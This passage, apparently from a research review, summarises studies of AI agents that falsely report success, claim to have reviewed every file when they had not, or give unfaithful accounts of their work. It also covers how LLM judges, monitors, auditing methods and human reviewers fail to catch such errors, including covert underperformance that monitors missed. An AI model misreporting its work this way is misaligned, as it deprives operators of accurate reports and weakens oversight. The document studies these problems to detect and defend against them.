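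Some of the airline and retail cases may not be failures. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a retail answer key in the original τ-bench required exchanging an item for an identical one, which the shop's policy forbids. An agent that instead made a permitted exchange and reported it would count as a false success. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* release corrects wrong expected actions across the airline, retail and telecom tasks.

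An agent can also reach the correct final state while violating a mandatory rule, such as one requiring a policy check. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) call this "corrupt success" in *Beyond Task Completion*. According to Advani's summary, 27% to 78% of the successes reported on τ-bench contained procedural violations. The agent can truthfully report such a task as complete without mentioning the step it skipped.

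### Why LLM judges did worse than word counts

Advani asked five LLM judges whether agents had completed their tasks in τ²-bench runs. Some prompts included the whole log, some left out the closing message, and others required the judge to work through a checklist or go turn by turn. The best AUROC for telling false successes from real ones was 0.64, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 without the closing message. Most results were between 0.48 and 0.58, close to chance.

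Simple text classifiers reached an AUROC of about 0.83 on tasks that were not in their training data. They count words and pairs of words in the closing message, and learn from labelled runs which ones are more common in false successes. Since the labels also came from the closing message, a classifier might only learn the search phrases used to assign them. Advani tested this by training a classifier on everything except the closing message, and its AUROC on a random split of the data fell only from 0.934 to 0.924.

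The judges could not query the database, and *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) points out that a judge reading only text cannot see files or records outside it. This may have contributed to their poor results, but they could read the tool calls and what they returned. Giving three of the judges the benchmark's task specification, including the expected actions, also made little difference.

Advani's explanation is that judges take confident language as evidence of success. Whatever the actual outcome, they gave runs with phrases such as "successfully" completion scores 0.27 to 0.36 higher than runs with phrases such as "I cannot". Confident language is probably only part of the explanation, because removing the closing message raised Sonnet's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64. On AppWorld, where there is no closing message, the best judge's AUROC was 0.54. Judges there tended to treat a long series of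 calls as a sign of completion, even if the calls only read data.

Two of the paper's comparisons make the classifiers look better than they are. In one, a classifier reached 0.95 on AppWorld at separating false successes from failures the agent had reported. The agent's own "success" or "fail" entry already separates those two groups, and an operator needs to know which of the "success" entries are false.

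In the second comparison, each method could flag 10% of τ²-bench runs for human review. The classifier found 72% of false successes and the best judge found 13%. However, the precision figures imply that about 7% of the classifier's test runs were false successes, compared with about 45% of the judge's. At 45%, even a perfect judge could find only 22% of the false successes by flagging 10% of runs. AUROC does not depend on the share of false successes, so it gives a fairer comparison, with 0.83 for the classifier and 0.64 for the judge.

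The classifiers also depend on the vocabulary of one business. When Advani trained them on airline runs and tested them on retail runs, or the reverse, the AUROC was about 0.69. Adding 100 labelled examples of each class from the new domain raised it to 0.83. Half of the runs flagged at the 10% level were false alarms, so the method is suitable for choosing runs for human review but not for rejecting work.

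### Claiming to have read every file

A false account of the work is especially hard to notice in a review, because a list of findings does not show which files the reviewer skipped. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench to measure such false accounts. Its five tasks are a security audit, an infrastructure review, a release check, a review of 240 mathematical proofs, and a sprint plan based on 519 documents. The files for each task fit within the context window of every proprietary model tested, so those agents had room to read them all. The prompts asked the agents to explain how they had scoped the review.

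Twelve models did each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code tasks. This left 1,140 runs.

The researchers counted a file as touched if the agent's tools returned at least one line that appeared in no other file, so a single search result could be enough but a file name was not. Files read by the agent's subagents also counted. A run in which GPT-5.6 Sol saw only 57% of the lines in the proofs therefore counts as complete, because it saw something from each of the 240 files. A stricter definition would find more incomplete reviews, but the lenient one ensures that any agent accused of a false claim had missed every distinctive line in at least one file.

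Agents still left at least one file untouched in 774 runs (67.9%). An LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, compared the report from each of these runs with the list of untouched files.

| What the agent did | Runs | Share of incomplete reviews | Share of all runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsely claimed a full review | 409 | 52.8% | 35.9% | 58.2% |
| Did not disclose the gap | 213 | 27.5% | 18.7% | 42.0% |
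| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Touched every file | 366 | – | 32.1% | 32.4% |

Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. These two groups make up 80.4% of incomplete reviews overall, and their share ranges from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna.

In one extreme false claim, Claude Sonnet 5 reported that it had read all 240 proofs in full when it had opened only one. Omissions are less clear-cut. GPT-5.6 Terra truthfully wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" in the release check, but did not mention that it had not opened 85 of them. Readers who think "misleading" is too strong for such cases can use the 52.8% figure instead.

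The researchers planted one to four defects in each task. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed these about 1.8 times as often as agents that touched every file (58.2% against 32.4%). They missed more because they had left material unread. Agents reported 83.2% of defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. When agents admitted a gap, their readers knew that the review was incomplete, but these agents missed even more defects, partly because many of their runs came from the proof review, where the defects were hard to find.

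These rates come from demanding reviews. Smyth and colleagues used large sets of files with scattered evidence because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaiming. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model.

### Reports to real developers

Yang and colleagues studied SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They sampled one report from each of 435 sessions and compared its claims with the agent's earlier records. In 162 reports (37.2%), at least one claim was unfaithful, meaning that the records contradicted it or did not establish it. Fifty-seven reports contained three or more unfaithful claims. Some of the claims that the records did not establish may have been true.

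To see what such claims look like, the researchers also examined cases in which a user had challenged a claim and the agent had admitted the problem. They classified 339 claims:

| Type of claim | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had pushed the change to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | An agent reported "All clean" from a line that showed only that a checking program had run |
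| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | An agent presented a guess about why an audio player was silent as the established cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent called a new fix "deployed and healthy" when the health check concerned an older version |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories. They cover only the problems that users noticed. Several examples mix false claims with real achievements. The 225 tests did pass, so a developer who looked for evidence of success would have found it.

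Resolving a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns (median three). The agents spent an average of 12.7 minutes responding and running tools, not counting the time users spent between messages. Some of this effort went into finishing or repairing the work, so the false report did not cause all of it. The averages cover only the disputed cases, not all 435 sampled reports, and many of the unfaithful claims in those reports may never have been disputed.

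Yang and colleagues used their findings to build FaithDetector, which has GPT-6 Astra split a report into claims and check each one against the agent's records, guided by the four categories. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Simple question |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims found | 87.0% | 59.7% |
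| Alarms that were right | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Macro-F1 | 93.1% | 80.4% |

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for faithful and unfaithful claims. The published rates imply that about 480 of the 2,356 test claims were unfaithful. FaithDetector found about 420 of these and wrongly flagged about 40 faithful ones.

Even the simple question worked better than Advani's results with judges might suggest. The model was newer, and its task was probably easier, since it compared a report with the records instead of deciding whether the final state was right. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their labels may share some of the detector's errors. The method also cannot catch a false claim that the records support, such as one based on a forged confirmation.

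Reports should probably name the version they concern, the conditions of each check and what remains unverified. In the plugin case, the agent could have reported that the plugin started in 19 milliseconds with a stand-in for the real program, and that nobody had yet tried it in the real one. It hung when the user tried it there.

### Three denominators

The headline percentages answer different questions. The last column below converts them to shares of all runs or reports.

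| Study | What counts as a false or misleading report | Headline figure | Share of all runs or reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, airline and retail | The agent claims success after failing | 45–48% of failed runs | About 10% |
| Advani, AppWorld | The agent records success after failing | 75.8% of failed runs with a recorded verdict | About 41% for the two designs |
| Smyth and colleagues | The agent claims a full review or leaves a gap undisclosed | 80.4% of incomplete reviews | 54.6% |
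| Yang and colleagues | At least one claim contradicts or exceeds the records | 37.2% of reports | 37.2% |

The headline figures make airline and retail agents seem less truthful than the coding agents in SWE-chat, but their rate of unfaithful reports is much lower across all runs because most of their runs succeeded. The last column can't be used to rank the agents either, because the studies used different models and tasks. A report with twenty claims also has many more chances to be unfaithful than a closing message that Advani checked only for a claim of success.

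The misleading share of incomplete reviews can rise even when misleading reports become less common overall. In a separate experiment with 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents. Requiring them raised the misleading share of incomplete reviews from 80.7% to 93.8%. But the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195, so misleading reports fell from 46% to about 31% of all runs, a result an operator would prefer.

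Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 coding sessions and found that inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of the problems developers complained about. The overall rate of problems was falling, so false reports did not necessarily become more common.

### What the counts imply about intent

None of these counts depends on whether an agent meant to mislead. Advani compares a claim with the state of the system, Smyth and colleagues compare it with the files the agent opened, and Yang and colleagues compare it with the records of the work. These comparisons still require interpreting the claim's wording, but that can be fairly consistent. The OverclaimBench judge assessed each incomplete review eight times and gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them.

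Calling a false report a lie would require evidence of what the agent had concluded before writing it. An agent may report success by mistake because its own check missed an error, as about 39% of first checks on wrong solutions did in the terminal tests. In a follow-up to the proof review, models that approved a faulty proof restated the faulty step correctly, then reported that they had checked the argument line by line. Smyth and colleagues suggest that the models may have recognised a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the written proof.

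Training may also encourage false reports. If a grader sees only the agent's summary, a convincing claim to have finished can earn the same reward as finishing. Smyth and colleagues did not test this explanation, but they cite OpenAI, which attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, but 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were still misleading.

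## Do a second model or a human reviewer catch what the agent misses?

If an agent's own checks and reports are unreliable, an operator can have a second model or a person review the work. The benefit depends on how often the reviewer catches the errors the agent missed, which may be less often than the reviewer catches errors in general.

Suppose two checks each miss 39% of wrong outputs. If their misses are independent, both miss an error 15% of the time (0.39 × 0.39). If they miss exactly the same errors, the second check adds nothing and the figure stays at 39%. For two checks with the same miss rate *m* and a correlation of φ between their misses, the share that both miss is

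*m*² + φ*m*(1 − *m*).

The table applies this to the 200 wrong outputs in the earlier example. The middle row uses the average correlation between the errors of nine LLM judges in a study described below. That correlation matches the miss rate only by coincidence.

| Correlation between the misses | Errors that both checks miss | Undetected errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 15% | 30 |
| 0.39 | 25% | 49 |
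| 1 (identical) | 39% | 78 |

A second check also adds false alarms. If each check independently flags 10% of 800 correct outputs, the number sent to a reviewer rises from 80 to 152.

### Different models, similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guesses. On another, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13%. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If an operator chooses a more accurate judge from a rival company, its errors may therefore be less independent than the operator expects.

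The 60% figure leaves out questions that only one of the two models got wrong, so it is not a miss rate. It still matters for a judge that compares each answer with its own, because such a judge passes any wrong answer that matches. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves for this reason. The judges also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge that gets a question wrong marks the right answer as an error.

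Adding more judges helps surprisingly little. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were related, for example whether one contradicted the other. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. For *k* judges with an average correlation of φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

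Nine judges with a φ of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same φ could never raise this number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine judges was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have reached about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors were independent, the expected number would be less than one. The best single judge scored 71.8%, and on two other datasets the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. However, an operator needs labelled answers to know which judge is best.

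Some of these shared errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, because Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. But the figure was also about two votes in a test where the judges chose the better of two replies.

A second model should probably also reach its verdict before it sees the first one's. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) reports that a false claim from an earlier screening can change an LLM judge's verdict even when the judge can inspect the evidence. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that its monitors mostly failed to notice when a model did poor work without saying so.

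### A judge whose notes never reached the gate

An operator can also miss errors that a judge has noticed. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand in English and Mandarin. A program generated test conversations with five to nine customer turns. An LLM judge scored each conversation on intent, brand voice and personalisation, and could add a note about a suspected bug. A separate release gate decided whether the conversation passed.

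In one batch, human review found nine recurring problems. According to the paper, the gate caught two of them (22%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 55%). In a batch of 100 conversations, human review confirmed 23 defects and the gate flagged nothing. With so few defects, the true catch rate could still be as high as 14%. Judging by the conversation numbers, the second batch seems to include the first, so the two results are not independent. The gate passed all 100 conversations, so the two catches may have come from the judge's log of low scores.

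In a set of 220 conversations, the judge wrote a bug note on 125. Of these notes, 114 described a problem with the cart or with confirming an order, and the judge had lowered the brand voice score for 113 of those conversations. Its rubric had no category for keeping track of an order, asking for confirmation, recovering from a mistake or safety. Half of the 30 recurring problems that people confirmed across all batches fell into these missing categories. In one test, a customer asked what was in the cart, mentioned a dairy allergy and told the agent to confirm anyway, and the judge recorded this under brand voice too.

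The low scores had no effect, because the gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no response or broke a fixed rule. All 220 conversations passed. The 0% catch rate is therefore a result of how the company connected its software, and provides little evidence about what an LLM judge can detect.

Zhang and colleagues recommend adding the missing categories and letting them block a release. That might also stop many good orders. The judge wrote notes on 57% of conversations, but when two people independently labelled a sample of 80, one found defects in only 15 and the other in 9. If the samples are comparable, many of the judge's notes were false alarms, though the study did not measure how many.

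The two people did not find the same defects either. They disagreed on eight conversations, and in seven of these one person had missed a real defect, so human review undercounts defects too.

These results come from one agent and one customer, and the test conversations deliberately overrepresent difficult cases. A single analyst established the 23 defects. The authors used the product's internal logs and work for a company, Lumivate, so they have a commercial interest in the subject, although their results don't make the product look good.

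### Fifty-seven programs that no auditor blocked

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) tested how many errors repeated reading by different models can find. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote short Python functions. Dong kept 110 that passed the visible tests but failed hidden ones, and 150 that passed both. Auditor models read each function with its specification and visible tests, and could grade a finding as a blocker or as advisory.

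| Auditor | Defective programs flagged | Correct programs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra, eight readings | 30.0% | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight readings | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, eight readings, counting advisory findings | 59.1% | 34.0% |
| Three model families, twenty readings | 48.2% | 36.0% |

GPT-5.6 Terra caught 10.7% of the defective programs in a single reading and about 30% in eight. If each reading had an independent 10.7% chance of catching each defect, eight would have caught 60%. Across twenty readings, models from three families raised no blocker on 57 of the 110 defective programs and flagged more than a third of the correct ones.

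These results do not show that models are unable to detect half of all defects. A program counted as "not flagged" if no reading graded a finding as a blocker. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made at least an advisory comment on 65 defective programs, but only 53 had a blocker from any of the three families. At least 12 of the 57 unflagged programs therefore received a comment, though perhaps not about the actual defect. When Dong added more models, for a total of forty readings by six families, the number of programs that no model flagged fell to 32.

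The hidden tests may also have required behavior that the specification left open. Two model raters agreed that this was true of 44 of the 57 programs. An auditor who reads only the specification and the visible tests has little basis for calling such a program wrong. This explanation is incomplete, because at least one reading flagged 43 of the 68 programs the raters put in this category. One of the raters was also the agent that ran the research, and no person checked the ratings.

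Finally, the 110 programs had already passed one set of tests. An auditor would presumably catch a larger share of all the errors a model makes, since those include obvious ones. For an operator who already runs tests, though, the errors that tests miss are the relevant ones.

A second check of a different kind did much better. In another of Dong's experiments, a conventional program and a model looked for planted faults in 140 scientific data tables. The program found 92 and the model 65. Together they found 112 and missed 28, close to the 26 they would have missed if their errors were independent. The program flagged none of 140 clean tables, and the model flagged four.

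The same was true of reported results. A program that traced each number to its source caught all 49 reports that contradicted their own records, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong number appeared throughout. The model flagged 23 of those 25, usually by recalculating the result, and gave a sound reason in 21. It also flagged 12 of 74 reports that were meant to be clean, and 8 of those flags correctly identified mistakes in the test materials. The files in this test were small and had artificial faults.

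### People checking an agent's work

Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. The main worry with human reviewers is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into following wrong advice and missing a problem that the system did not flag.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people catch a coding agent's silent defects. Thirty-six people used the agent on six short Python tasks. Its code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed a test in two, and passed the test despite a silent defect in two. Participants fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), although the researchers had told them that the test covered only basic functions. In 79% of the cases they got wrong, they rated their confidence at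 4 or 5 out of 5.

Few of these failures came from simple neglect. The table follows the 71 tasks through the stages of a successful check.

| Stage | Tasks that reached it |
|---|---|
| Some checking beyond the required test | 65 |
| A check of a risk relevant to the task | 40 |
| Evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognition of the defect | 30 |
| A successful fix | 26 |

The other two fixes came from a generic check and from reading the code. Most losses occurred because people reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code. In a billing task, for instance, the program ignored refunds. Rerunning the example would not have exposed this, but a test with one charge and an equal refund would have.

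Advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects and beginners fixed 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen their results. Their checks were better targeted in the second round, though no more frequent.

A visible failure also made people more alert, though perhaps not for long. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had just six participants, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

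A better display can make reviewers faster without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 people judge answers from a web-browsing agent, half of which were wrong. A new interface listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence for each. With it, people took an average of 230 seconds to correctly reject an answer, down from 271 with the old display. Overall accuracy was 77%, compared with 73% for the old display, but that difference is too small to mean much with so few people. People who accepted a wrong answer were also more confident with the new interface, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6. The green ticks beside the requirements may have contributed, because they repeated the agent's own assessment that it had met them.

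### Approval habits and review load

Permission prompts are an example of review that people have to do all day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the prompts in which its coding agent asks to run a command. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, reported 93% and called it "approval fatigue" when people stop paying close attention.

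If 97% of commands are safe, a perfect reviewer approves 97% of them, so a high approval rate does not by itself show carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, which could not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. Auto mode, in which a model, not the user, reviews commands, blocked 89% of the same commands.

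The published counts also show that the testers would have added little to the automated reviewer. They caught only six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode let through. If their misses had been independent of auto mode's, they would have caught about 16.

The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what, and they had no files of their own to lose. Developers protecting a real database may be more careful. Anthropic also published these results to justify a change to its own product. In Anthropic's own test, an earlier version of auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped its instructions. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

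Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the most direct evidence here that a heavier review load lowers accuracy, although testers who got through many prompts may already have been hastier. It is also the closest evidence on how well reviewers catch rare errors, since each tester saw only one dangerous command. Neither this study nor the one on silent defects varied how common errors were, so they cannot separate the effect of rarity from that of fatigue or habit.

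If reviewers' accuracy does fall with load, escalating more cases can be nearly useless. In the example of 1,000 outputs, the 202 flagged ones contain 122 errors, and the 198 least confident of those that passed contain another 66. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the errors, or 110, when they see only the flagged outputs. If reviewing both groups reduces this rate to 60%, they catch 113 of the 188 errors, which is three more for about twice as many reviews. Below about 58%, they would catch fewer errors than before. The cost formula assumed a fixed reviewer accuracy, but it should use the accuracy at the load that the threshold creates.

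*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends capping each reviewer's load and using automated rules for low-risk, reversible actions. It also suggests slipping known errors into the queue to test whether reviewers catch them.

Another option is to batch small decisions into one larger one. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people consider a plan more carefully, but they may also reject plans over taste. Nobody has shown that they catch more errors this way. Irreversible actions would still need their own approval.

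The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system. They were less likely to correct wrong suggestions if doing so took extra effort or if they had a favourable attitude towards AI. A review screen that lets people approve with one click but requires a written explanation to reject would therefore encourage approval.

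### Which cases to send, and what to show

Escalation also assumes that people do better on the cases the agent finds difficult. Two experiments reached different results on this.

In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025), a model and paid raters checked the accuracy of 1,918 AI-written sentences. The model was right on 87.7% of them and the raters' majority verdict on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the model was least confident, the raters were right 71.3% of the time and the model 60.5%. Sending only those sentences to the raters raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

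*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested the same approach on harder material, including graduate-level science questions and the detection of deception. Accuracy rose only from 68.9% to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of items, so even perfect routing could not have raised accuracy above about 78%. The model's confidence did not identify those items well, and on the deception tasks it was no better than chance. The participants were members of the public, and specialists might have raised accuracy more. Before setting up escalation, an operator should test the actual reviewers on a sample of low-confidence cases.

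Reviewers' accuracy also depends on what they see with a case. Jain and colleagues showed different groups different parts of the model's work. Raters who saw only search results and quotations scored 79.3% on sentences the model had judged correctly, compared with 71.3% without help. They scored 64.0% on sentences it had misjudged, compared with 61.5% without help, so the evidence did no measurable harm. Raters who also saw the model's reasoning and verdict did even better when the model was right, but significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Routing the difficult cases to people who saw only the evidence raised overall accuracy to 91.3%.

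Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they showed people the model's two most likely answers. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on items the model got right and by a statistically insignificant 5.3 points on those it got wrong. A handover message should therefore include the evidence, but the agent should probably withhold its opinion of whether the work is right, at least until the reviewer has formed one.

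Research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* found that people rely less on a system's recommendation if they have to decide before they see it, but this doesn't guarantee a better final result. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave its opinion before or after they gave their own. However, doctors and AI together did not clearly outperform AI alone.

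Recording a first judgment also exposes the harm that advice does. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026), 51 people judged medical images before and after seeing an AI system's output. On the 27 unambiguous images, the output led them to correct 61 wrong decisions but also to abandon 40 right ones. A comparison of average accuracy alone would have shown a gain of 1.5 percentage points but not the 40 new errors.

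Most of this evidence comes from artificial tasks. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real work, where reviewers also gain experience. When Jain and colleagues repeated their experiment with more practised raters, the search results and quotations no longer helped, and showing the model's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made the raters less accurate than they were without help.

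## How is the rate of undetected errors estimated?

In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, reviewers can find the 122 errors among the 202 flagged outputs, but nobody has labelled the 798 that passed, which contain another 78 errors. An operator can estimate the number of undetected errors by auditing a sample of the outputs that passed. Indirect methods use a judge's verdicts, planted errors, the overlap between two reviewers, or problems that come to light later.

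### Why flagged cases are misleading

Of the flagged outputs, 60% are wrong, but this rate can't be applied to the rest because the check flagged only outputs that seemed suspicious. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for what partial labels alone can establish. In the example, anywhere from none to all of the 798 passed outputs could be wrong, so the raw error rate could be anything from 12.2% to 92%.

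Adding complaints to the count can make the estimate more misleading, because the result looks complete. Suppose customers report 10 of the 78 undetected errors. The operator then knows of 132 errors, 10 of which passed the check, and calculates a miss rate of 7.6%, when the true rate is 39%. Statisticians call this verification bias, and Begg and Greenes analysed it for medical tests in 1983.

Complaints are also a poor guide to trends. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how the image-sharing platform Pinterest measures the share of views that go to forbidden content. That share correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports. One reason the paper gives for not relying on reports is that some users don't report content they were looking for. Similarly, a customer who receives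 too large a refund has little reason to complain.

Automatic alerts also miss failures. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) examined 36 publicly documented AI incidents and found that no monitoring alert had fired in 19 of them. People discovered those 19 through an audit, a manual review or a complaint. The count excludes failures that nobody has discovered, so the true share of failures that trigger no alert is probably higher.

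### Auditing a random sample

The most direct method is to sample uniformly at random from the outputs that passed the check, then establish the ground truth for each one independently of the check.

Suppose an auditor examines 200 of the 798 passed outputs and finds 20 errors. The estimated error rate among passed outputs is 10%, with a 95% interval of about 6.6% to 14.9%. This implies about 80 undetected errors in all 798, with a range of 52 to 119. The flagged outputs contain another 122 errors, so the estimated miss rate, or the share of all errors that went undetected, is about 40%, with a range of 30% to 49%.

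The operator needs about four times as many audits to halve the width of the interval. Estimating a 10% rate to within two percentage points takes roughly 860 audited outputs. That is more than the example contains, so a small operation would have to pool several batches.

The rate of undetected errors could still be above zero even if the audit finds none. As with Learn-then-Test, if about 300 cases are checked and all are correct, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of cases checked. The table shows how the limit changes when the audit finds one or two errors.

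| Outputs audited | Upper limit, no errors found | One error | Two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.7% | 6.2% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

The operator has to choose the sample size in advance. Someone who keeps auditing until they find 300 cases in a row without an error will eventually succeed, even if the true error rate is above 1%.

These limits also assume that the cases are independent, and fifty bookings under the same fare rule are not. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a system that extracts values from technical datasheets, where a detector of faulty runs raised no false alarms in 207 tests. If the tests had been independent, the upper limit on the false-alarm rate would be 1.4%. But they came from only 74 combinations of claim and model, which raises the limit to 4.0%, and from only 25 distinct claims, which raises it to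 about 11%.

Random audits often give a misleading error rate when the auditor cannot verify some outputs, perhaps because the database has changed since the agent did the work. Suppose 30 of 200 sampled outputs cannot be verified and 17 of the other 170 are wrong. Dropping the 30 gives an error rate of 10%, but the true rate in the sample could be anywhere from 8.5%, if all 30 are correct, to 23.5%, if all 30 are wrong. Saving the state of the system when the agent finishes would prevent much of this uncertainty.

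### Auditing risky cases more heavily

Most passed outputs are correct, so auditors who sample at random spend most of their time on outputs without errors. The operator can audit risky outputs more often, as long as the error-rate estimate corrects for the uneven sampling.

In the example, the passed outputs fall into three groups by the agent's confidence. Suppose the operator audits a quarter of the first two groups and half of the third.

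| Group | Passed outputs | Audited | Errors found | Outputs each audited one stands for | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most confident | 400 | 100 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Middle | 200 | 50 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Least confident | 198 | 99 | 33 | 2 | 66 |
| Total | 798 | 249 | 36 | | 78 |

The audit found errors in 36 of the 249 outputs it examined (14.5%). This overstates the overall error rate because risky outputs are overrepresented in the sample. Weighting the audited outputs to correct for this gives an estimated 78 errors among 798 outputs, or 9.8%. A simple random audit would need roughly 400 outputs to be equally precise.

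Sampling by confidence group works even if the agent's confidence is badly calibrated, since the groups need only differ in their error rates. Choi and colleagues tested this method on GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions, 80.5% of which it got right. With 200 labels, the typical error of the estimate was 4.6 percentage points when they took equal numbers from each group and 2.5 points when they sampled each group in proportion to its size. Equal sampling did badly because most answers were in one large group, which got too few labels. A simple random sample would have had a typical error of about 2.8 points, so proportional sampling helped only a little. The gain is greater when errors are concentrated in a small group that the operator can identify.

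Pinterest uses a continuous version of this method every day. An item's chance of selection depends on its number of views multiplied by a risk score, plus a small constant so that no item has a zero chance. Each sampled item counts in inverse proportion to its chance of selection. In three policy areas, the share of violations in the sample was 6 to 11 times as high with the risk score as with views alone. An operator of payment agents could replace views with dollars to estimate what share of the money was paid in error.

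Relying too heavily on the risk score to select outputs makes the estimate less precise. If an output had a 1-in-1,000 chance of selection and turns out to be wrong, it counts as 1,000 errors, so a single case can dominate the estimate. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, using the risk score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46% compared with using views alone. Raising the score to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as using it directly, even though 20% of the sampled items were violations. Making the risk score less accurate widened the interval by up to 63%, but the estimate stayed correct on average.

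### Correcting an imperfect judge

An LLM judge can label every output cheaply, but it makes mistakes, so the share it flags can differ from the true error rate. In 1978, Rogan and Gladen published a correction for the same problem in disease screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to LLM judges.

Let *s* be the judge's sensitivity, the share of wrong outputs that it flags, and *c* its specificity, the share of right outputs that it passes. If a share θ of all outputs is wrong, the judge flags a share

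*f* = *s*θ + (1 − *c*)(1 − θ).

The first term is the errors it catches and the second is its false alarms. Solving for θ gives

θ = (*f* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1).

In the example, the check flags 20.2% of outputs, with a sensitivity of 61% and a specificity of 90%. The formula gives 0.102 / 0.51, or 20%, which is the true raw error rate. Multiplying this by the miss rate of 39% gives undetected errors in 7.8% of tasks.

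The denominator, known as Youden's *J*, measures how well the judge separates right outputs from wrong ones. Here it is 0.51, so a one-point mistake in the flag rate changes the estimate by about two points. With a *J* of 0.1, the estimate would change by ten points. A judge with a *J* of zero flags right and wrong outputs equally often, and the formula gives no estimate because it would divide by zero.

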